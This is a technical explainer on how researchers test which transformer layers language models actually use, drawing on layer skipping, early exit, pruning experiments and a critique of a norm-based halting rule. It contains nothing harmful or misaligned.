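# Which layers a language model uses at inference: evidence from layer skipping and early exit

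## What is a layer, and what could it mean for a model to use one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The layers have the same design, but each has its own learned weights. Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B have 32 layers each, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Normally every piece of text goes through every layer, whether the model is finishing a stock phrase or working on a physics problem.

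Researchers can leave out some of a model's layers, or stop before the last one, and look at what happens to the output. If the output stays the same, whether the model was using the missing layers depends on what "using" a layer means. The literature gives the word several meanings, and the same model can count as using different layers under different meanings.

### One token's path through the model

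Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is the token's starting state. The model keeps one state for each token through all its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this state the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current state and adds the result to that state, so at any depth the state is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far.

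Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens: in "The capital of France is", attention can carry something about "France" to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's state on its own. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the steps for the Llama and Qwen families like this:

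$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, and $h_1$ is the embedding. The sum $a_l + m_l$ is the layer update, which is what layer $l$ adds to the residual stream. It equals the state after the layer minus the state before it.

Norm is a normalisation step that rescales a vector to a standard size. It acts only on the copy that each part takes as input, so the residual stream keeps its full length, which tends to grow from layer to layer. An update of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one, so late layers must make larger updates to turn the residual stream by the same angle.

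The output head comes after the last layer. It normalises the final state and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the model picks or samples the next token from them.

### Prompt, response and cache

After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. This changes the weights but not the number or order of the layers.

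An instruction-tuned model handles a request in two phases, which *Void in Language Models* (Shemiranifar, 2025) measures separately. During prompt processing, the model computes states for the input tokens, many of them in parallel. During response generation, it produces one token at a time, appending each to the text and running it through the layers to produce the next.

The two phases are connected through attention. In each layer, attention derives three vectors from a token's state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the response grows, so the model stores them for each layer in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The last prompt token directly yields the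 first word of the response, but every other prompt token can influence the response only through its keys and values.

### Skipping, exiting and deleting

Take a small model with six layers and write $u_1$ to $u_6$ for their updates. In a normal run the final state is

$$h_7 = h_1 + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 + u_5 + u_6.$$

Skipping layer 4 means setting $h_5 = h_4$, so that the state passes unchanged to layer 5. Layers 5 and 6 still run, but on an input that lacks $u_4$, and their own updates come out different:

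$$h_7' = h_1 + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_5' + u_6'.$$

A skip therefore does two things at once. It takes away one update and it disturbs the later ones.

An early exit after layer 4 applies the output head to $h_5$ to choose the next token, without running layers 5 and 6 for that token. This is formally the same as skipping every later layer. However, an early exit gives only the output head a kind of input it never received in training, whereas skipping a layer and then resuming gives such input to the later layers.

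Both methods leave gaps in the key-value cache when they choose layers separately for each token. If one token exits after layer 4 and the next continues to layer 6, attention in layer 6 has no key or value for the first token. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) fill the gap by copying the token's exit state to each layer it missed and computing that layer's keys and values from the copy. They accept that this introduces some error.

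Deleting layer 4 permanently removes its weights and leaves a five-layer model for all inputs, which saves memory as well as time. Without retraining, the shortened model's outputs match those of the original with layer 4 skipped for every token. Retraining breaks the match because the remaining layers adapt to the deletion. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes the related point that removing a component from a trained model shows how much that model depends on it, but not how well a model trained without it would perform.

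### Why a network can survive a missing layer

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, so if layer 4 is skipped, layer 5 still receives a vector of the usual width that lacks one of the sum's many terms. If each layer replaced the state instead, layer 5 would depend on input in the form layer 4 produces, and skipping layer 4 would give it input in a different form.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from two kinds of trained image-recognition network. VGG, an older design without the additive structure, fell to chance accuracy whichever layer they deleted. A residual network with 54 blocks barely changed, apart from modest losses when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image. They attribute the difference to the number of routes information can take. VGG has only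 one route, so deleting any layer cuts it. In a residual network, information can pass through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. The six-layer model has 64 routes, and 32 remain without layer 4.

The number of routes through the network explains why a model can skip layers, but it doesn't show that skipping is harmless. The remaining routes may not carry the information needed for the answer, and image networks are only a rough guide to language models.

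The additive structure keeps every intermediate state the same width as the final one, so the output head can be applied to any of them. Applying it to $h_2$, $h_3$ and so on shows which token the model would predict at each depth. This technique, called the logit lens, performs the same operation as an early exit, but the model still runs to the end. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that predictions for some words are fixed in the first blocks, while others change until the last.

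The lens detects only what lies along the directions the output head responds to. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 factual questions and tried to identify each model's answer from its state alone. With states from late in Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for 94% of test questions, and it still worked for 94% after Rana removed every component of the states along the output directions of the answer words. So a state can carry information about an answer that the lens would miss.

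### From saving computation to measuring it

These methods began as ways to use less computation on easy inputs. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) gave a network a learned halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step; the network moves on to the next input once the numbers add up to 0.99. Training penalized every extra step, and the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the size of the penalty, which Graves had to set by hand. On Wikipedia text the method improved predictions little, but the network used more steps on spaces between words and on ends of sentences, which Graves already treated as a finding about the data. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied one shared layer repeatedly and let each token position stop on its own, copying its state forward from then on. The average number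 of steps was 2.3, 3.1 and 3.8 for questions that required one, two and three supporting facts. Schuster and colleagues (2022) applied early exit to text generation, using a confidence-based halting rule to decide after each layer whether a token needed more computation, and reported speedups of up to three times. Shemiranifar (2025) then used a halting rule for analysis, applying L2 adaptive computation, which tracks changes in the length of the state, to identify which layers a trained model activates.

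### Three meanings of "used"

To count the layers a model uses, we need to define "used", and people define it in three ways. A layer may count as used if it changes the model's hidden state by a large amount, if the answer can be read out after that layer but not before, or if removing it changes the answer. An engineer who only wants a faster model doesn't need to choose a definition, as long as the output stays good.

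A toy model shows how far these can come apart. The prompt is "The capital of France is", and the only candidates are "Paris" and "Rome". The state has four numbers and starts at (0, 1, 0, 0). The output head takes the first number as the score for Paris and the second as the score for Rome, and ignores the other two. There is no normalisation, and there are four layers:

- Layer 1 adds 0.1 to the third number, as a marker for France.
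- Layer 2 adds 10 to the fourth number, which no later layer takes as input.
- Layer 3 multiplies the third number by 30 and adds the result to the first.
- Layer 4 is a backup. If the first number is below 30 times the third, it tops it up to that value.

| Layer | State after it | Size of update | Logit lens after it | Answer without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | Rome | Rome |
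| 2 | (0, 1, 0.1, 10) | 10 | Rome | Paris |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0.1, 10) | 3 | Paris | Paris |
| 4 | (3, 1, 0.1, 10) | 0 | Paris | Paris |

The full model answers Paris. Layer 2 matters most by the size of its update. Layer 3 matters most by the lens, since Paris first takes the lead there. Layer 1 matters most by removal, since it is the only layer whose removal alone changes the answer. A halting threshold of 1 on update size would mark layers 1 and 4 as unused, but skipping both would change the answer to Rome. Removing layers one at a time is also misleading, because the model still answers Paris when only layer 3 or only layer 4 is removed, but answers Rome when both are.

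Trained models show the same disagreements. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, measured how much each layer changes the state's direction. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo changes it very little, yet removing that layer cut accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. They also proved that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose least active layer has an arbitrarily small effect on direction but takes accuracy to zero when removed. The proof uses the same mechanism as layers 1 and 3 in the toy, in which a later layer amplifies a small change made by an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues found a milder disagreement in Llama 3.1 70B, where layers in the second half change the state much less than those in the first but matter about as much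 for the token the model is currently predicting.

The relative size of a layer's update still partly predicts how much accuracy a model loses without that layer. Borobia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the two in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that mixes ordinary attention with a variant that needs less computation, and 0.27 in Falcon-H1-0.5B, another small model.

Readout and removal can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored every attention and MLP part of a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on factual prompts. The first score applied the output head to what the part adds. The second replaced that output with the part's output on a different prompt and measured the change in the final logit. For most prompts and layers the second score was smaller, although it should be at least as large, since a replacement can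 also disrupt everything downstream. It was smaller because later parts made up for the loss, as layer 4 does in the toy example.

A state can also contain readable information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that three quantities were readable from the states of small transformers trained on bracket sequences, including the nesting depth and the most recent bracket still open, but only the open bracket affected performance. Rana tested for use directly, by shifting the state of a wrongly answered question toward the average state for the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose answer is readable jumps from 32% after layer 14 to 71% after layer 15. In all four models, the shifts corrected at most 1% of wrong answers before such a jump and 83% to 97% near the end of the network. Rana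 suggests, but did not test, that the answer may reach the last token's position only at the jump. If so, attention at layer 15 would move an answer there that earlier layers had worked out at other positions, and a readout at the last token would not show those layers' contribution.

Removing a layer comes closest to testing what we ordinarily mean when we say an answer depends on it, but the result can err in both directions. If another layer takes over the removed layer's role, the test hides a real dependence. Some of the damage may also come from later layers failing on input unlike any they received in training, which would overstate the removed layer's importance.

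## What does a model lose when layers are removed?

The simplest removal experiment skips the same layer for every token. A researcher runs the same texts through the intact model and through the model without that layer, with no retraining. The difference in predictions measures the damage from removing the layer. Repeating this for each layer shows how the damage varies with depth.

### One layer at a time

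*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of how removing each layer on its own affects a transformer's predictions. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other single layer barely worsened the model's predictions.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed each layer in turn from sixteen models in the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 8 before layer 7. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' top predictions. Changes to the first and last few layers caused most of the damage, and swapping middle layers did less harm than removing them.

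At 95% agreement, one token in twenty still changes, which matters a lot when a model writes a long answer. The detailed comparison of predictions covers only GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence for Llama and Qwen comes from three benchmarks on which the model picks among given answers or predicts a single word.

Removing the first layer makes a model spread its probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues think this layer works as an extension of the embedding table, so removing it gives the later layers input quite unlike what they usually receive. Similarly, the last layer seems to act as part of the output head. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the last layer of Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention part raised it to 7.65, and removing only its MLP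 raised it to 12.35, so nearly all the damage comes from losing the MLP.

From their profiles and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers attend mostly to nearby tokens and join fragments into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up meanings. A simple classifier reading the states can best tell a river bank from a robbed bank around the middle layers, yet the logit lens still shows no confident prediction there.
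3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many MLP neurons each raise the scores of particular tokens. These neurons are densest at about 85% of the model's depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

The layer-removal results alone support only the coarse conclusion that removing layers near either end does more damage than removing layers in the middle. The evidence for finer divisions comes from classifiers, attention patterns and neuron counts. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries are approximate and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

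### Are the middle layers interchangeable?

If removing a middle layer does little harm, the middle layers could all be doing the same job. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested this on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, without changing any weights. In separate tests, they skipped a block of middle layers, ran it in reverse order, shuffled it, ran all its layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the results, or replaced every layer in it with a copy of the centre layer. They then compared the median score over five benchmarks.

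Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage, more even than skipping them. If the middle layers all did the same job, this should have been nearly harmless, so each must add something different. Reversing or shuffling them did less damage than skipping them, so a middle layer can still add something useful when its input comes from a different layer than usual. A layer may therefore be contributing something even if the model still works without it.

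Layer order matters more on some tasks than others. Running the layers in parallel and averaging their outputs lowered most scores gradually, but scores collapsed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model solves by writing out the steps. Running the parallel block three times, feeding each averaged output into the next pass, recovered part of the overall drop in scores. This would make sense if some layers contribute only after others have transformed their input.

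### Removing a quarter of the model, or half

To remove many layers at once, researchers need a way to choose them. Men and colleagues score each layer by how much it turns the state, a measure they call block influence. With $h_l$ for the state that enters layer $l$, it is

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and texts. A layer that leaves the state's direction unchanged scores 0, and one that turns it by a right angle scores 1. Changes in length don't count. The procedure is to run the model on ordinary text, sort the layers by score and delete the lowest.

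Men and colleagues deleted 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B this way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the original model scored 55.0. The paper gives the shortened model's score as 52.2 in its text and 54.69 in its results table, a small loss either way. Removing 27% of Llama-2-7B's parameters lowered its MMLU score from 45.39 to 43.96. On XSum, where the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article, the shortened 7B model's score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The paper's headline figure for this model, 86% of the original performance, is an average over thirteen benchmarks, including XSum.

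Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers. For a block of $n$ layers they computed the angle between the state entering the block and the state leaving it, at the last token of each text:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

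They tried every starting layer, removed the block with the smallest average distance, and connected the layers on either side. The chosen block was usually deep in the network but did not include the final layer. As an optional last step, they "healed" the model with a small amount of further training on web text.

MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removal of about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B and 20% in the first Qwen models. After healing, prediction of ordinary text got slowly and steadily worse with every layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K with any amount of removal.

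These papers made it common to describe deep layers as mostly redundant. They tested models from 2023 and earlier and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. Work since 2025 has tested newer models on written answers, and removing layers looks much more harmful in those tests.

### The result depends on the test

The scoring method alone can change which layers look important. A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options, by comparing the probabilities of the answers as continuations of the text, or by letting the model write freely and looking for its answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, scored the same MMLU questions in all three ways while removing single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With either kind of probability scoring,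 only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

Their other tests vary the task as well:

| Model and test | How the model answers | Largest drop from removing one layer | Where removal hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Picks a continuation | 30 points | Early layers |
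| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA (maths problems) | Picks an option | 6 points | Early and middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B, key-value lookup | Scored by probability | 80 points | First few layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Writes out a solution | 60 points or more | Early and middle layers |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Writes out a solution | Over 50 points | Layers 6, 23 and 35, among others |

Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends on shallow layers and reasoning on middle and deep ones. Their data fit the retrieval claim fairly well, although the older Llama-1-7B also lost accuracy on the lookup task without layer 8 or layer 10. The data support the reasoning claim less well. On GSM8K, removing early and middle layers hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance most, and Qwen3-8B's critical layers are scattered from near the start to the very end. The evidence for a "reasoning layer" at some typical depth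 is weak, even if reasoning tasks do use more of the network.

How much a layer matters can also depend on the input. On elementary science questions, removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy less when the prompt included supporting evidence, especially for middle and deep layers.

A label such as "reasoning" doesn't predict very well how removing layers will affect a task. Gromov and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning test and found that any removal hurt Llama-2-70B on it. Sun and colleagues count it as a test of meaning that tolerates rearranged layers, and Song and colleagues found that removing single middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the score. These experiments used different models, though, and removing a block is harsher than removing one layer.

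*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes a more careful comparison by following individual questions. It starts with questions that a model answers correctly both in its own words and from a list of candidates, then removes parts of the model and tests it again. Often the model can no longer produce the answer but still picks it from the list. Some of the information that seemed lost was therefore still in the model, but the model could not use it to write the answer without seeing the list.

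*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete results for instruction-tuned models. The researchers removed about a quarter of the layers, chosen by block influence, and then fine-tuned each shortened model on the intact model's responses. The table gives the share of the original score that remained, averaged separately over seven multiple-choice tests and four tests of generating maths solutions, code or summaries.

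| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.5% | 46.8% |

The first column overstates how much ability the shortened models keep, because a model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. WinoGrande, one of the seven tests, offers two options per question, so guessing scores about 50%. Llama scores 74% before any layers are removed, so a model that only guessed would still "retain" 68% of its score. On maths problems with open answers, a model that guessed would retain almost none of its score.

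Accuracy still falls sharply on tasks where the model must write out its answer. Removing a quarter of the layers without fine-tuning cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9% and Qwen's from 89.4% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems raised accuracy to at most 51.5% for Llama and 65.2% for Qwen.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Their results only loosely fit the common view that removing early layers does more harm than removing deep ones. Several early layers of Qwen could be removed with little loss, while some deeper ones were essential for maths or code, and the critical layers differed between models. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close brackets properly in code. Without layer 24, Mistral gave valid answers but then rambled, which its benchmark scores didn't reflect.

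Summarization held up well in most tests that removed a single layer, but not when the researchers cut layers from the end. After they removed Llama's last eight layers and fine-tuned it, the model kept 63% of its score on GSM8K (math) and 3% of its score on XSum (summarization). When they chose the eight layers by block influence instead, it kept about 75% of both scores. Which ability suffers more can depend on which layers are removed, even when the number is the same.

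### Why long answers are fragile

Part of the gap between picking an answer and writing one is simple arithmetic. Suppose every token has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of containing a mistake that spoils the answer. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Take an intact model with an error rate of 0.1% per token, and suppose that removing a few layers raises the rate to 1%:

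| Length of answer | Intact model | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 tokens | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 300 tokens | 74.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 36.8% | 0.004% |

On a test with one-token answers, the accuracy of the full and pruned models differs by less than a percentage point, so removing the layers would look harmless on most benchmarks. When an answer takes 300 tokens, about the length of a worked maths solution, the full model is usually right and the pruned model almost never is.

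In practice, a wrong token doesn't always ruin an answer, because many tokens can change without affecting the result and a model can correct its own mistakes. If it corrects a share $r$ of them, the effective error rate is $\varepsilon(1-r)$. A model with a raw error rate of 1% that corrects nine mistakes in ten has an effective rate of 0.1%, and gets 74% of its 300-token answers right. If removing a layer lowers the correction rate to one in two, only 22% of those answers are right, even though the raw error rate hasn't changed. Removing layers can therefore hurt long answers both by causing more mistakes and by reducing the share that the model corrects.

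Models trained to reason at length should lose the most when layers are removed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further trained to write long chains of reasoning. One test was AIME24, a set of thirty competition maths problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME24 score fell sharply when the first layer was removed and was near zero with a tenth of the layers removed.

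Intact reasoning models usually do better when they can use more tokens for reasoning. Wang and colleagues varied the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-8B still benefited from extra tokens after losing one layer, but hardly at all after losing two or three. The smaller s1.1-7B was already badly impaired after losing one layer, and almost every layer mattered when removed on its own.

The shortened models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated some 30-token sequence at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping responses rose from 10% to 40% after one layer, chosen by block influence, was removed, and to 100% after two. Stopping the loops didn't restore the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning cut looping almost to zero, but the models still scored well below the originals on long problems. Penalising repeated tokens lowered accuracy further.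 With one layer missing, a strong penalty reduced Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12%.

Some evidence suggests that the models also checked their work less. An automated judge counted how often s1.1-7B verified a step on AIME24, and removing one layer reduced the average from 2.2 to 0.9. Fine-tuning raised it to 2.3 but didn't restore the model's ability to benefit from longer thinking. So either the new checks caught fewer mistakes than the original ones, or less checking wasn't the main reason the model lost that ability.

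An experiment by Shrestha and colleagues separates compounding from a plain loss of skill. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, once requiring only the answer digit and once letting it write freely:

| Model | One token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven of 28 layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| Removed, then fine-tuned | 74% | 59% |

Accuracy is lower in every row when the model has to write, and the proportional drop is largest after layers are removed. But the largest loss, from 96% to 37%, occurs when the model produces only one token, so errors can't compound. The shortened model is worse at arithmetic. In one worked solution, a shortened model set the problem up correctly and then computed 32 × 6 as 364.

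Gromov and colleagues found similar evidence. They had shortened versions of Llama-2-70B write out a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed as flat as it did without one until a large fraction of the layers had been removed. If small errors always built up over a long text, accuracy should have fallen much sooner. The test isn't decisive, because the intact model scored only about 43% with a chain of thought against 69% without, so it had less accuracy to lose. The written reasoning may also contribute little to a factual answer, in which case mistakes in it would matter less than in a maths solution, where each step depends on the one before.

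Compounding can turn a small loss into a large one, but the initial loss was often not small in these models, which had a quarter of their layers removed. Compounding probably explains more of the damage from milder removals, such as removing one layer from a reasoning model.

### What an average over inputs hides

All these experiments remove the same layers for every input and report an average, which doesn't show whether different inputs need different layers. Suppose we test two models on a hundred questions, removing either layer A or layer B. Removing A makes the first model get questions 1 to 10 wrong, and removing B makes it get questions 11 to 20 wrong. Removing either layer makes the second model get questions 1 to 10 wrong. Both models lose ten points whichever layer we remove, so their averages are identical. But a method that chose which layer to skip for each question could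 always skip one in the first model without losing accuracy. In the second model, it would have to keep both layers for questions 1 to 10.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average score. When Men and colleagues cut Llama-2-7B by 27%, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rose from 71.62 to 74.71. Some answers must have changed from wrong to right, but the average would not show whether others changed from right to wrong. To find out whether different inputs need different layers, researchers have to record which removals change the answer to each question, or let the choice of layers vary with the input.

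## Can layers be marked unused from their activations, and skipped without harm?

Removal tests are a slow way to find out which layers a single question needs, because a 32-layer model takes 32 extra runs per question, and far more to test combinations of layers. It would take much less computation to record the activations in one ordinary run and pick out the layers that seem to do little. Block influence works roughly this way, but it averages over many texts before any layer is removed. Shemiranifar instead decides for every token at every layer, and reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does better on MMLU when it uses only about 30% of its layers. This is surprising given the losses from fixed removals, and the rule that selects the layers looks at only one number per layer.

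### How the rule works

Shemiranifar and Mostafa Dehghani introduced L2 adaptive computation in *L2 Norm Guided Adaptive Computation* (2023) to save computation. The L2 norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The method tracks the length of the state from layer to layer and uses it to decide how much computation an input gets. It needs no trained router or extra term in the training objective. On a synthetic task it matched the best existing methods, and in image classification it improved both accuracy and efficiency. *Void in Language Models* applies the same signal to language models that are already trained.

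Write $h_0$ for a token's embedding and $h_t$ for its state after layer $t$. The progress of layer $t$ is the change in length:

$$\delta_t = \lVert h_t\rVert - \lVert h_{t-1}\rVert$$

The halting threshold depends on all the progress values so far, $\Delta_t = \{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_t\}$:

$$\lambda_t = \alpha\,(\max \Delta_t - \min \Delta_t)$$

The rule marks layer $t$ unused if $\delta_t < \lambda_t$. The researcher chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the rule stricter.

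Suppose a token's state has length 10 at the start and 14, 15, 15.5, 15.2, 17 and 25 after each of six layers. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the rule gives:

| Layer | Length before and after | Progress | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 14 | 4 | 0 | Used |
| 2 | 14 → 15 | 1 | 2.4 | Unused |
| 3 | 15 → 15.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | Unused |
| 4 | 15.5 → 15.2 | −0.3 | 3.44 | Unused |
| 5 | 15.2 → 17 | 1.8 | 3.44 | Unused |
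| 6 | 17 → 25 | 8 | 6.64 | Used |

At layer 2 the progress values are 4 and 1. The threshold is 80% of their difference, or 2.4, so layer 2's progress of 1 falls short. At layer 6 the largest value is 8 and the smallest is −0.3, so the threshold is 80% of 8.3, or 6.64. Two of the six layers count as used, so the layer usage for this token is 33%. The first layer counts as used whenever it lengthens the vector at all, because a single value has no spread and the threshold is therefore zero.

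### What it takes to count as used

The threshold is high. If the smallest progress so far is zero, a layer counts as used only if it lengthens the vector at least 80% as much as the layer with the largest progress so far. With progress values of 10, 0, 7, 7, 7 and 7, the rule marks only the first layer as used, although four of the others add a good deal of length. Marking a layer unused therefore shows only that its progress is well below the largest so far, not that nothing happens there, as Shemiranifar's term "void" suggests.

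The number of layers counted as used also depends on the order of the progress values. The six values in the table give two used layers, but the same values sorted from smallest to largest would give three. The rule compares each layer only with the maximum progress up to that point, so the layer with a progress of 1.8 passes when the larger values come later. Because this maximum never goes down, a large jump in an early layer raises the threshold for every layer after it.

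A layer that shortens the vector always counts as unused, however much it changes the state, because its progress is negative and the threshold never is. It also makes things harder for the layers that follow, since it lowers the minimum and so widens the spread. Suppose some layer shortens the vector by 5. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a later layer that sets a new record must still lengthen the vector by at least 20 to count as used. In general, if the smallest progress so far is a negative number $m$, a record-setting layer needs

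$$\delta_t \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,|m|,$$

which is four times the largest shortening at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 49 times at $\alpha = 0.98$, a value that Shemiranifar uses for some examples.

Shemiranifar describes removing an absolute value from the 2023 method's threshold. This doesn't change the threshold, because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative. An absolute value around the progress itself would have mattered, because a layer that shortens the vector a lot could then count as used.

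### Length is what later layers can't see

Suppose a layer changes a state from (3, 4) to (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so the progress is zero, and the rule marks the layer unused if the threshold set by earlier layers is above zero. Yet the layer added (2, −4), which is nearly as long as the state itself, and turned the state by 53 degrees. Its block influence would be 0.4, a very high score. If a layer instead changes (3, 4) to (6, 8), the progress is 5 and the block influence is zero.

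The next layer will treat (3, 4) and (6, 8) as the same input. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the normalisation step that Llama-style models apply before every attention part, every MLP and the output head appears as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of components in the vector. Dividing by the length removes it. The model also multiplies each component by a learned weight, but these weights are the same for short and long vectors. So the rule measures the one property of the state that normalisation hides from every later part of the model.

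The problem isn't confined to special cases like (3, 4) and (5, 0). For an update $u$ that is small compared with the state $h$, progress is approximately

$$\delta \approx \frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \frac{\lVert u_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $u_\perp$ is the part of the update at right angles to the state. The first term is the part of the update that points along the state, and it usually dominates unless the update is almost exactly at right angles. Take a state of length 100 and an update of length 20. If the update points along the state, progress is 20 and the direction doesn't change. If it is at right angles, the state turns by 11 degrees, but progress is only about 2. The rule gives the layer that changes nothing about the direction ten times the score.

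Length still has an indirect effect, because a given update turns a longer vector less. Adding (2, −4) turns (6, 8) by 27 degrees, compared with 53 degrees for (3, 4). Skipping a layer that only lengthens the state would therefore make the updates of every later layer turn the state more. This gives the rule some connection to the output, but it is far from showing that a layer with little progress contributes nothing.

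Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared each layer's input and output by cosine similarity, which is one minus block influence. They chose a measure of direction because, they argue, a measure that responds to length would count a drift in the representation's scale as a change in the representation itself. They tracked length separately and found that it changes little over the first 60% to 70% of layers and then rises steeply.

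In a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-7B, the steep rise in the state's length would begin somewhere around layers 17 to 20. Its direction starts changing earlier. Goel and colleagues found bands of lower similarity starting as early as layers 2 to 6 and continuing to the last layer. Over much of the network, Qwen's layers therefore change the state's direction but barely change its length, so a rule based on length would mark them unused.

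### Tokens with enormous vectors

The effect of a large early jump is clearest in a few unusual tokens. In many language models, the first token's state vector suddenly becomes far longer than the others, which is called massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced this to one early layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the first token's largest values grow several hundredfold. The state's length then stays stable through the middle layers.

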